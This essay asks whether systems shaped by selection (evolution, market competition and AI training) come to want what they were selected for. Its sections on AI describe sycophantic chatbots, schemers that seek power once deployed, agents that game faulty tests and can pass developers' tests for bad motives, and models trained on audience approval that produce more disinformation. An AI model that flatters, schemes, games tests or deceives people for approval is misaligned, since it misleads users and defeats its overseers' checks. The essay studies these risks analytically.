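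These experiments leave other worries untested, including whether an evolved agent would be indifferent to being switched off, a question Ecoffet and colleagues raised. They also saw a hopeful side to agents pursuing something other than what the search rewarded. People have used reason to question the desires that evolution gave them, and they value love and justice for more than their effect on reproduction. An artificial agent might question its evolved goals in the same way, but it might equally reason its way out of a concern for people.

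## Does a selected system want what it was selected for?

Natural selection is the one large precedent for a selection process that produces creatures that want things other than what it selected for. Traits spread when their carriers left more descendants, yet people want food, sex, status, warmth and a pleasant view, and few treat these as a means to more children. Rayo and Robson point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) that people will give up offspring to get other goods, which would make no sense if they cared only about offspring.

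### Squirrels and sugar

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers who oppose building superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, see this history as a warning. They explain why in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

One of their examples is a squirrel, which hides nuts because it has an urge to, probably without knowing that the nuts will feed it in winter. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes could hide nuts as part of a plan, but it would need a brain that understood winter, eating and mating, and how they connect. Its ancestors had to survive many winters before such a brain could have evolved. Random variation could much more easily produce a slight urge to hide nuts, and squirrels with the urge survived more often.

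A taste for sugar, like the hunger that Ecoffet and colleagues mention, helped our ancestors but misleads us now. It spread because sweet food was usually nutritious, although the people who had it knew no chemistry. Today, someone who ate only the tastiest food available would probably find it harder to attract a partner and have children.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve a network's score. Gradient descent strengthens whatever mechanism most easily raises the score, whether or not the programmers intended it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots that flatter their users. They think current models have learned "make the user say you helped" instead of "help the user", because both fit the same training ratings. They predict that a superintelligence with goals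 acquired this way would pursue something that seems pointless to us, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

The strongest part of the argument is that selection produces proxies, which can fail in new conditions. The networks that alternated between eating and refusing, instead of learning to recognise food, are a small example. It is harder to show that the proxies are unpredictable, or that a powerful AI would pursue them even if people died as a result. A biologist who knew what our ancestors ate might well have predicted that we would like sugar, though perhaps not that we would invent diet cola.

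### Fitness as a measure

Some critics reject the premise that evolution ever had reproduction as a target. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness and argues that, under each one, fitness can measure how intense selection is. On this view, biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Suppose a breeder likes pale moths and lets mostly pale ones mate. The genes for paleness leave more copies, so by definition they have high fitness. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and fitness measures how strongly. It would be odd to say that she is selecting for fitness itself. In English cities, soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths became common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became common again. Each colour had the higher fitness while selection favoured it.

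These critics also argue that people have mostly kept the wants that selection gave them, even though contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children. Sex alone was never enough, because infants need years of care to survive. Selection therefore also favoured a wish to look after them, which most people still have. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by neglecting or killing infants, and tended to have fewer children than farmers, who could put children to work. But with infanticide the mother still goes through a dangerous pregnancy, so cheap contraception may have changed more than these critics allow.

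Sperm banks are a harder case for the critics, because few men are interested in donating even though it could give them many genetic children with little effort. The critics can answer that selection could not have favoured such an interest, because our ancestors had no sperm banks. That explains the indifference, but critics who give this answer also accept that creatures can understand how to meet the selection criterion and not care about meeting it.

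If the critics are right, developers who train an AI towards one constant objective may get a closer match between what the system wants and what it was selected for than evolution did, because their criterion doesn't keep changing. That is less reassuring for anyone who would leave goals to an open environment, where selection has no fixed aim for the survivors to inherit. The survivors would have a mixture of wants, each favoured by the conditions at the time.

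### Success by head count

Cannell offers a more cheerful reading in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, he argues, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilisations that died out in this way. We could not be here if our own ancestors had failed, but other species' failures would still have left traces. Cannell also points out that some people consciously want many descendants, and that their genes would become more common if everybody else stopped having children.

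A reader of Cannell's essay objects that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not necessarily the population itself. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also lowers everyone's reproduction, by 20% once it is universal. Its share keeps rising, because carriers always do better than the non-carriers around them. When everybody has it, each individual leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 successors where it used to leave one, and the population shrinks by 12% a generation. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, although it would have made the population grow.

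The same reader accuses Cannell of choosing an extreme outcome and then saying that evolution had been searching for it all along. Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger groups, which limits such harmful genes, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure.

Neither of them claims that most people try to maximise their descendants. Cannell even suggests that minds built to do only that would probably have been a bad design. He argues that selection met its criterion, which leaves open what the selected minds want. A family of AI systems with billions of copies would be equally successful by this measure whether or not its members cared about people.

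### Two levels of learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) disputes the comparison between evolution and AI training. He is answering people who expect AI abilities to leap ahead suddenly while the methods that kept the AI under control stop working. He points out that evolution worked on two levels. Selection slowly altered the genes that build a brain, and each brain then did its own learning. At two updates a second, a conservative estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Then the generation dies, most of what it learned disappears, and selection makes one small adjustment to the genes. AI developers instead use most of their computing power to train one large network directly.

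In the sugar example, Yudkowsky and Soares treat our ancestors' environment as the training and the modern world as the place where the results of training go wrong. But a modern child learns from the beginning in a world that already contains ice cream. Pope therefore treats ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs, and the differences between them as weak evidence about how one trained system will behave somewhere new.

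Quintin Pope compares evolution to a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps. He argues that other manufacturers would learn almost nothing from studying the explosions. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because we could dismiss any case with a known mechanism that doesn't apply directly to AI. In an exchange over the *Response*, a defender of the example answers that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes.

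Pope's argument weakens the sugar example as evidence about ordinary training, but not the example of the flattering chatbots, because their flattery was a result of AI training rather than an analogy to it.

Pope's argument is a reason for more concern about goals left to selection. He calls the "near-total misalignment" between human values and genetic fitness an easily predicted consequence of evolution's two levels. He says that no sensible developer would build a learner whose own reward function leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Researchers who evolve reward functions for learning agents choose the two-level arrangement on purpose, and in Habitats the rewards need not include anything people value. Their experiments don't come close to evolution's imbalance between learning and selection, which makes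 them safer than the setup Pope describes, but they share the two-level arrangement he blames for the mismatch in values.

Pope's allies seem to agree. In a discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, one of them stresses that neither he nor Pope wants to imitate evolution and hope that human values emerge. He was responding to the worry that a second run of evolution under similar pressures could produce creatures with the same fitness, or even similar behaviour, whose ideal world would be terrible by our standards.

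### Why have wants at all?

An animal could in principle have no wants and act by reflex alone, or it could want only to have descendants. Economists have modelled why selection would favour a range of wants instead.

*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares nature to an employer and the individual to an employee. Detailed instructions fail when the employee meets a situation nobody foresaw. They also multiply quickly. Specifying the right choice between every pair of 100 foods would take 4,950 instructions, while a creature that always picks the food with the higher value needs only 100 values. Economists call such a set of values a utility function.

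According to Robson, the values attach to food, and not just to offspring, because an individual has too few offspring to learn from. In his model, somebody chooses many times between two sources of food with unknown yields. If she judged each source by the number of children that followed, she would have only a handful of births to go on. The amount of food gives her much more evidence, and her inherited liking for it reflects how food affected the offspring of many earlier individuals. Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue, which can't calculate to the end of the game and so scores a position by which pieces remain and how they are placed. The weights for such a score could come from analysing many complete games.

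In a companion paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson argues that any rule that does as well as possible, whatever the yields, must act as if it contained this utility function. Vromen objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003) that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

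### A taste that makes up for ignorance

How strong should such a want be? Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an agent that can accept or refuse an option, such as food that is dangerous to get. It succeeds, meaning that it survives to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. The agent values success at 1 and gets an extra pleasure y from accepting. Let Δ be the true difference, p − q, and let δ be the agent's estimate of it. The agent accepts if

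y + δ > 0.

For reproduction, it would be best to accept whenever Δ > 0. A small change in y affects only the cases in which the agent is undecided, where δ = −y. The best y is therefore the one at which accepting and refusing are, on average, equally good in those cases:

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0.

Suppose that when the agent's estimate is δ, the true difference averages a + bδ. Then a − by = 0, which gives

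y = a/b.

If the agent judges correctly in the undecided cases, a is zero, and the best taste for food is none at all.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Here a = 1/6 and b = 1/2, so the best taste is y = 1/3. These assumptions imply that the agent succeeds 50% of the time without the taste and 52.5% with it. An agent that knew q and had no taste would succeed 55.6% of the time.

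Now suppose the agent learns the true value of q but keeps its taste. It accepts if 1/3 + p > 1/3, which is almost always, and its success rate falls back to 50% because its taste corrects for a mistake it no longer makes. This is a simple version of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a proxy that fails because the agent that has it has become better informed.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change an agent's desires more easily than it can correct the agent's beliefs. In their example, a mutation can easily make somebody like carrots a little more, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a far more complicated series of changes.

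Their model also implies that how strongly people want something is a poor guide to its value. People who enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need to enjoy courtship too. Wants can be strongest where people's own judgement is least reliable (where b is close to zero). Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example, because nobody can refuse to do it for long. Wants may also depend on what is in view. Most people find cashews harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. A hunter may judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but badly misjudge the risk of a future famine, so selection can favour a stronger desire for food already within reach.

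If this is right, proxies are at least partly predictable. Someone who knew exactly how an agent misjudged its environment could calculate its tastes. In practice that is hard to know, and the calculation also assumes that selection has had time to find the best value of y.

### Satisfaction that resets

Selection may also affect how long satisfaction lasts. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, assume that a brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, and that people can't tell apart two options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. If the range had to cover everything from starvation to plenty, most everyday choices would feel alike. In their model, the best solution is a single threshold, where a person is fully happy if she does at least as well as she could have expected, and otherwise not happy at all. They compare this to the pupil of an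 eye, which adjusts to the light so that differences remain visible.

The threshold for happiness has to move as conditions change. In the simplest case, yesterday's result is the best prediction of today's, so a forager is happy if she gathers at least as much as she did the day before. If she gathers 10 kilos of fruit, then 12, then 11, she is happy on the second day and unhappy on the third, even though she gathered more than on the first. On average, she is no happier in good times than in bad. When neighbours share the same weather, their results help separate her effort from her luck, so she compares her improvement with theirs.

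A forager who understood this might gather less today to make tomorrow's threshold easier to beat. Rayo and Becker note that people tend to underestimate how much they will adapt, which would protect them from this temptation. Robson and Samuelson argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (2011) that selection may have separated the utility that drives choices from the utility people experience. That could explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

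Nobody has shown that evolved AI systems would have the limits assumed in these models. If they did, no fixed amount of anything would satisfy them for long, and what satisfied them would not reliably predict what they would pursue.

### Several motives behind one record

AI developers can see how a system behaved during training, but have to infer what it wants. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest a way to do this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They divide an AI into cognitive patterns, computations that influence its actions, and ask which patterns would cause behaviour that leads training to strengthen those patterns. They define a motivation as a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some outcome.

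In a causal diagram of a coding agent, the agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how highly an automated judge rates the code. These results determine the agent's reward. Reward gives the patterns behind the actions more influence over the finished system, and that influence affects what happens in the world once people use the system.

The Redwood Research essay describes equally fit motives that aim at different points in this diagram. Fitness-seekers want reward or continued influence. Schemers want something that comes later, such as a world full of paperclips, and need influence to bring it about. Another system might have a collection of unrelated urges, which might include passing tests and pleasing the judge. Once deployed, a schemer would probably try to gain power, while the system with unrelated urges might behave much as before.

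The motive the developers intended may not be among the fittest. If some of the tests used to score an agent's code contain mistakes, an agent that tries to write correct code will fail those tests, and one that only wants to pass will score higher. Developers can correct the tests. They can also change the training instructions to ask for the behaviour that earns reward, so that an agent loses no reward by obeying.

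Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training always to produce the fittest motive, because training is limited and the starting point matters. Much of current models' behaviour still comes from the human writing they first learned from. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes a schemer more likely, but scheming takes extra reasoning, and training may favour faster routes to the same score.

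Developers could test for these motives by credibly offering an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. One that wants to stay in use should refuse, and so should one with good intentions. If the developers discard every agent that accepts, they remove the reward-seekers but may keep a competent schemer. Ofria's digital organisms passed his test in a similar way.

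A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, uses the example of people to show why the motive matters. Selection favoured curiosity, a taste for risk, a desire for status and a wish for children in at least some of our ancestors, and people who differ in these traits now lead very different lives. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main influence on what AIs want. The model also omits culture, which accounts for much of human motivation. Once AI systems can remember more and communicate better with one another, their motives may keep changing during use, long after developers have finished testing them.

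## What does competition among firms and investors select for?

A firm can survive as long as it earns enough to stay in business, whatever its managers want. Since the 1950s, economists have used this point to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. Real managers rarely know enough to do so, and many don't seem to try. But if competition eliminates firms that earn too little, the survivors may behave as if they had maximised profit. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. They have made a similar argument about investors. Mathematical models support both arguments only under particular conditions.

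### Success without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximise profit" is useless advice for a manager who can't see the future, because any decision could have many outcomes. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of heavy losses, it makes no sense to ask which one maximises profit.

The economy selects firms by their results. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one of the roads has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, because travellers on the other roads will run out of petrol. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, even though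 nobody has changed route.

He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and all employers truthfully tell a researcher that they haven't changed their workforces. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm ends up using less labour, even though no firm changed its workforce.

A long record of success doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. To know how much luck contributed to a century-old company's survival, we would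 need to know how many companies started out.

Alchian thought that managers copy firms that have done well rather than act at random. This copying explains customs such as standard mark-ups, and managers sometimes innovate by copying badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. But he claimed only that survivors do better than their actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

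Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, criticised economists who asked businesspeople how they made decisions, comparing this to asking octogenarians to explain their long lives. In a passage that *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reproduces, he went further than Alchian. He argued that even a firm acting from habit or by chance would prosper and expand if its behaviour happened to match profit maximisation, and would lose resources if it did not. He concluded that economists could assume firms maximise profit, because the assumption summed up what a firm needs to do to survive.

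### What Friedman left out

Sidney Winter examined this argument in his Yale dissertation, which he published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls building simple models of an industry in which firms competed and evolved. Friedman's conclusion turned out to depend on several assumptions Friedman had never mentioned.

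Some of the conditions are Lewontin's, applied to firms. At least one firm must already be maximising profit, and profitable firms must use their earnings to grow and keep doing what made them profitable.

Winter later developed his criticism with the economist Richard Nelson in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. As Collins explains in *Nelson and Winter's An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, they gave several reasons why inferior rules might survive. Firms may never discover the best rule, or early events may put them on a path that doesn't lead to it. As some firms grow and others shrink, the market changes, and a different rule may become the best.

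Friedman's conclusion holds in a special case. Nelson and Winter modelled an industry in which prices never change and every firm can use the same technology. In their model, firms that maximise profit earn the most on their capital, reinvest those earnings, grow fastest and eventually dominate.

### Firms that survive by never paying their owners

When a firm's earnings depend on chance, maximizing profit conflicts with survival. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which owners divide a firm's earnings between reinvestment and dividends. Owners who want the most valuable stream of dividends, and who prefer money now to money later, will never leave more than a certain amount in the firm, so a long enough run of losses will eventually use up its reserve and the firm will fail.

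Suppose a firm gains £1 million in 60% of years and loses £1 million in the rest. If its owners withdraw everything above £10 million, it is certain to go bankrupt eventually. If it starts with £10 million and never pays a dividend, its chance of ever going bankrupt is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. After a very long time, almost all the surviving firms would be ones that had never paid their owners anything, so selection would have favoured the firms that were least useful to their owners.

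### How inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones

Prices cause a different problem. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) studied firms that cannot borrow and must buy their inputs with money kept from earlier sales. If owners are equally patient, a firm that maximises profit will drive out any firm whose returns are consistently lower. The economy as a whole can still work badly, even though this result seems to support Friedman.

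In one of their examples, four firms use the same input to make two goods, x and y. One unit of input produces these amounts:

| Firm | Good x | Good y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful. If firm 1 used 90% of a unit of input and firm 2 used the other 10%, together they would make 0.905 of x and 0.19 of y, which is more of both goods than firm 3 makes. A different split would make more of both goods than firm 4 does. An efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2.

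Whether it gets there depends on how consumers use the goods. Suppose they want x and y in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When firm 1 does well, it expands and produces so much x that the price collapses. Firm 1 then makes a loss and shrinks. Firm 2 expands in its place, and the price of y collapses. In simulations with such goods, the swings never died out. When the two goods were hard enough to substitute for each other, both efficient firms disappeared and only firms 3 and 4 survived.

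A better technology might not be able to get started in such a market. Blume and Easley simulated an economy that contained only the two inefficient firms, then added a newcomer with firm 1's technology. The newcomer lost its money even when it began with a third of all the capital. Competition failed in this model because nothing coordinated the two efficient firms, 1 and 2. If they merged, the combined firm could balance its production of the two goods and would drive out the others.

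A market for capital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If all investors correctly foresaw each firm's returns, they would never fund a bad firm, so there would be none for selection to eliminate. If their expectations differ, which firms survive depends on which investors survive, because a badly run firm can last as long as its backers keep investing. Blume and Easley give examples in which the mistaken backers grow richer.

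### Two investors and a coin

In the 1960s, the economists Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner argued that skilled investors would correct mistaken prices. Cootner reasoned that investors who forecast well would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more influence on prices.

A simple bet shows how this could happen. A coin lands heads 60% of the time. In every round, two investors split all their wealth between heads and tails. Money on the winning side doubles, and the rest is lost. Ana puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails, while Ben puts 80% on heads and 20% on tails.

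After heads, Ana has 1.2 times as much money as before and Ben has 1.6 times as much. After tails, Ana has 0.8 times as much and Ben 0.4. The average change in the natural logarithm of their wealth is

Ana: 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

Ben: 0.6 ln 1.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.085

Ana's log wealth grows by about 0.105 a round more than Ben's. This difference is also the growth regret of a lineage that behaves like Ben. In 50 typical rounds, with 30 heads and 20 tails, £100 becomes £274 for Ana and £1.46 for Ben, which leaves her about 187 times richer.

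Whatever the payout, Ana's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after heads and by 0.4/0.2 = 2 after tails. If they started with equal amounts and bet against each other for a shared pot, Ana would have more than 99% of the money after the same 50 rounds. The odds depend on how much money is on each side, so they would then be very close to the true 60 to 40, as Cootner expected.

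Ben nevertheless has the higher expected return. His wealth grows by an average of 12% a round (0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12), against 4% for Ana. But that average depends on rare runs of luck that make him enormously rich. Betting everything on heads would have an even higher expected return, 20% a round, but would ruin the investor the first time the coin landed tails. Selection favours the rule with the highest long-run growth rate, which gamblers call the Kelly rule.

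Competition here spreads a betting rule, regardless of why anyone uses it. Ben might be mistaken about the coin, or he might know the odds exactly and enjoy taking risks. Ana might have worked out the best strategy or be following a superstition. The result also doesn't depend on whether either of them benefits from the money. If Ana spent 15% of her wealth in every round while Ben spent nothing, her growth rate would fall by about 0.163 and Ben would overtake her.

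Blume and Easley proved a general version of this result in 1992. If one trader's rule gives a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than any other, that trader eventually owns everything. Rational traders don't always use such a rule, and when they don't, irrational traders can drive them out.

### Why accurate beliefs win in complete markets

People usually decide how much to spend as well as how to invest. Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) allowed for this and found stronger support for market selection. Their main result requires complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on any possible future event. For example, a claim might pay £1 if the next three coin tosses are all heads.

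The proof compares how two traders plan their spending. Let P be the probability that a trader assigns to some sequence of events, and q the price today of a claim that pays out if it happens. Let u′ be how much the trader would value a little more consumption in that case. The discount factor β measures patience. A β of 0.95 means that the trader values consumption in the next period at 95% of its value now. The trader's best plan satisfies

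β^t × P × u′ = λ × q

for every sequence of t events, where λ is a constant that depends on the trader's wealth. Otherwise the trader could do better by selling some claims and buying others.

Ana and Ben face the same prices. If they are equally patient, dividing Ana's equation by Ben's gives

u′(Ben) / u′(Ana) = constant × P(Ana) / P(Ben)

Suppose Ana correctly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and Ben believes 80%. After 50 typical tosses, the probability Ana gave to the actual results is 187 times the probability Ben gave. This is the same ratio as in the bet, and it keeps growing as the tosses continue. The economy produces a limited amount, so Ana's consumption can't grow forever and u′(Ana) can't fall to zero. Therefore u′(Ben) must grow without limit, which in the model happens only if his consumption shrinks towards zero.

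Ben accepts this outcome in advance. He sells his claims on futures he considers nearly impossible and buys more consumption in the ones he expects. One of the futures he had considered nearly impossible then happens.

The result doesn't depend on how much either trader likes risk. A gambler and a cautious saver with the same beliefs and patience will both survive or both vanish. This differs from the earlier bet because Ana and Ben can now choose how much to save for each possible future.

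Survival does depend on patience, so a trader with more accurate beliefs can still lose to a more patient one. If Ben's discount factor is 0.95 and Ana's is 0.85, his greater patience gains him ln(0.95/0.85) ≈ 0.111 a round. He loses slightly less than that, 0.105, through his false belief, so Ben survives and Ana vanishes.

Blume and Easley show that when traders can learn, the market favours those who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided they began by treating the truth as possible. Among these traders, it favours those with less to learn. If coin tosses are independent, a trader who knows this needs to learn only how often the coin lands heads. A trader who suspects that each toss depends on the last has to learn two numbers, and eventually loses out to the first trader. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley showed that the earlier conditions for survival were necessary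 but not sufficient.

Economists call the outcome Pareto optimal, which means that no other arrangement would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. In this model, each trader's own beliefs determine what counts as better off, so Ben's trades count as good for him even though they left him destitute. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a different measure of welfare for people who disagree about the future, and use it to consider whether restrictions on trade, such as borrowing limits and transaction costs, could leave people better off. Those restrictions could also weaken selection for accurate beliefs.

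### When mistaken investors survive

Real markets are incomplete, because nobody can buy a claim on most future events. Blume and Easley show that in such markets, investors with false beliefs can outlast investors with accurate ones. Suppose optimists push up the price of an asset. An investor who knows it is overpriced may sensibly save less and spend more now. The optimists keep saving and over time come to own nearly everything.

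De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that mistaken investors can also earn higher expected returns because they take more risk. As Ben's case shows, a high expected return doesn't ensure survival. But in 1991 the same economists argued that overconfident investors could come to dominate a market.

The coin shows how an error might help an investor. Suppose a cautious investor knows the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but splits her money about 52 to 48 because she dislikes risk. Another investor dislikes risk equally but wrongly believes the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Under a standard measure of caution, he would split his money about 61 to 39. His false belief nearly cancels out his caution, so his split is very close to the one that maximizes growth. His wealth grows at about 0.020 a round, and hers at about 0.007. If both keep reinvesting everything at these odds, he will eventually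 be far richer.

The calculation assumes that winning bets always pay double, and De Long and colleagues' 1991 model likewise takes prices as given. Blume and Easley object that investors in such a model aren't really trading with one another. If overconfident investors came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed investors might profit from them.

Good information can be a disadvantage when it costs money. In a model by Emanuela Sciubba (2005), some traders pay for information, but those who don't still survive. Prices partly reveal what the informed traders know, so the others can benefit from it without paying.

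### How strongly do markets select among real firms?

Economists who study real firms often measure productivity by the value of what a factory sells, because records of physical output are harder to find. This measure mixes efficiency with price. For example, a concrete plant that makes 100 tonnes per worker each week and sells it at £8 a tonne would earn £800 per worker, while a plant that makes only 80 tonnes but sells it at £12 would earn £960.

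Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from profitability using data on both prices and physical quantities from US factories that made simple products, such as concrete and bread. More efficient factories tended to charge lower prices. Efficiency helped a factory survive, but strong demand for its product seemed to matter more. The market selected for profitability, and efficiency was only one source of it.

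A concrete plant might be able to charge a high price because its product is better, because it delivers on time, or because the nearest competitor is 100 miles away. All three raise profits, but the last doesn't benefit customers. Survival is therefore a poor measure of how well a firm serves its customers, even in an industry this simple.

Selection can also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison (1994) that used realistic estimates of how organisations compete. The simulated industries took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survived if they gained a sufficient foothold early. An industry today may therefore contain many firms whose methods would lose in the long run, as well as some whose weaker methods will persist because they were established early.

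Size can protect weak firms too. Barnett (1997) argued that large organisations have advantages, such as established standing, that let them survive even when they compete badly. A small organisation without this protection has to compete well to survive. He therefore predicted that large survivors would be weaker competitors than small ones, and his data supported this.

Luck may matter most among the firms that look most successful. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens modelled firms whose results depend on both skill and chance. If good luck tends to persist and is occasionally enormous, the very best results increasingly come from luck over time, and selection can then favour less skilled firms. This is a model rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to be careful about copying the current market leader.

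### When does profit match public benefit?

A firm's profit is its revenue minus its costs. Its benefit to the public is the value of the product to buyers minus the costs to everyone, including people who had no part in the sale. Competition can select for public benefit as well as profit only when more profitable firms also benefit the public more.

Suppose firm A's product costs £6 to make and is worth £10 to a buyer, and firm B's costs £4 and is worth £9. A creates £4 of benefit with each sale and B creates £5. Even if A sells at cost, its buyers gain only £4. B can charge £4.50, leave its buyers £4.50 better off and still make a 50p profit. A can't match this offer, so B wins, and the public is better off too.

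Suppose that making B's product also causes £3 worth of pollution. B's total benefit falls to £2, below A's £4, but B still wins because neither B nor its customers pay for the damage. Economists call such a cost an externality. A £3 tax on each sale would raise B's costs to £7, so its best offer would leave buyers only £2 better off. A would then win, even if neither firm cared about pollution.

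Market power also breaks the link. If A has the only shop in town and B can't open one, A can charge nearly £10 and keep almost the whole benefit. Buyers who would have chosen B's better product can't get it. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, a firm that is the only producer of some good can't go out of business, however badly its managers run it, because as its output shrank, the price of the good would rise without limit and make the firm profitable again.

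Competition also fails when buyers can't judge what they're buying. Suppose B's product causes no pollution and seems to be worth £9, but is really worth only £7. It now creates £3 of benefit, less than A's £4, yet buyers still choose it. B has no reason to correct their mistake, and a rival that makes its product seem even better may take B's customers. Repeat purchases solve much of this problem for bread, because customers soon find out whether a loaf is stale. They help much less when the harm takes years to appear or when the seller knows far more than the buyer, as with medical treatment.

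## What do markets for AI products reward?

Someone using a chatbot can tell at once whether an answer is quick, clear and pleasant, but often can't tell whether it is right. Developers use customers' reactions to train their models and to decide which version to release. Customers therefore select among versions of a model as well as among companies.

### Training models on an audience's choices

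El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models compete for approval. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion weights. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

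For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20 from short character descriptions, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

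They report that sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains and the harms are on different scales. The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one, while the 14.0% is a relative increase in something rare. These are the percentages of texts in which GPT-4o, acting as a detector, found each problem:

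| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
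| Populism in elections | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Some of the headline pairs also combine results from different models or training methods. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism reported beside it came from Qwen. The two sales figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. Only the social media figures come from a single model and training method.

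The evidence for the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is especially weak. El and Zou ran the detector three times, and in two of the runs it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the remaining run. Qwen's pitches also became more misleading, but its win rate rose by at most half a point, so the deception can't have helped it much. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

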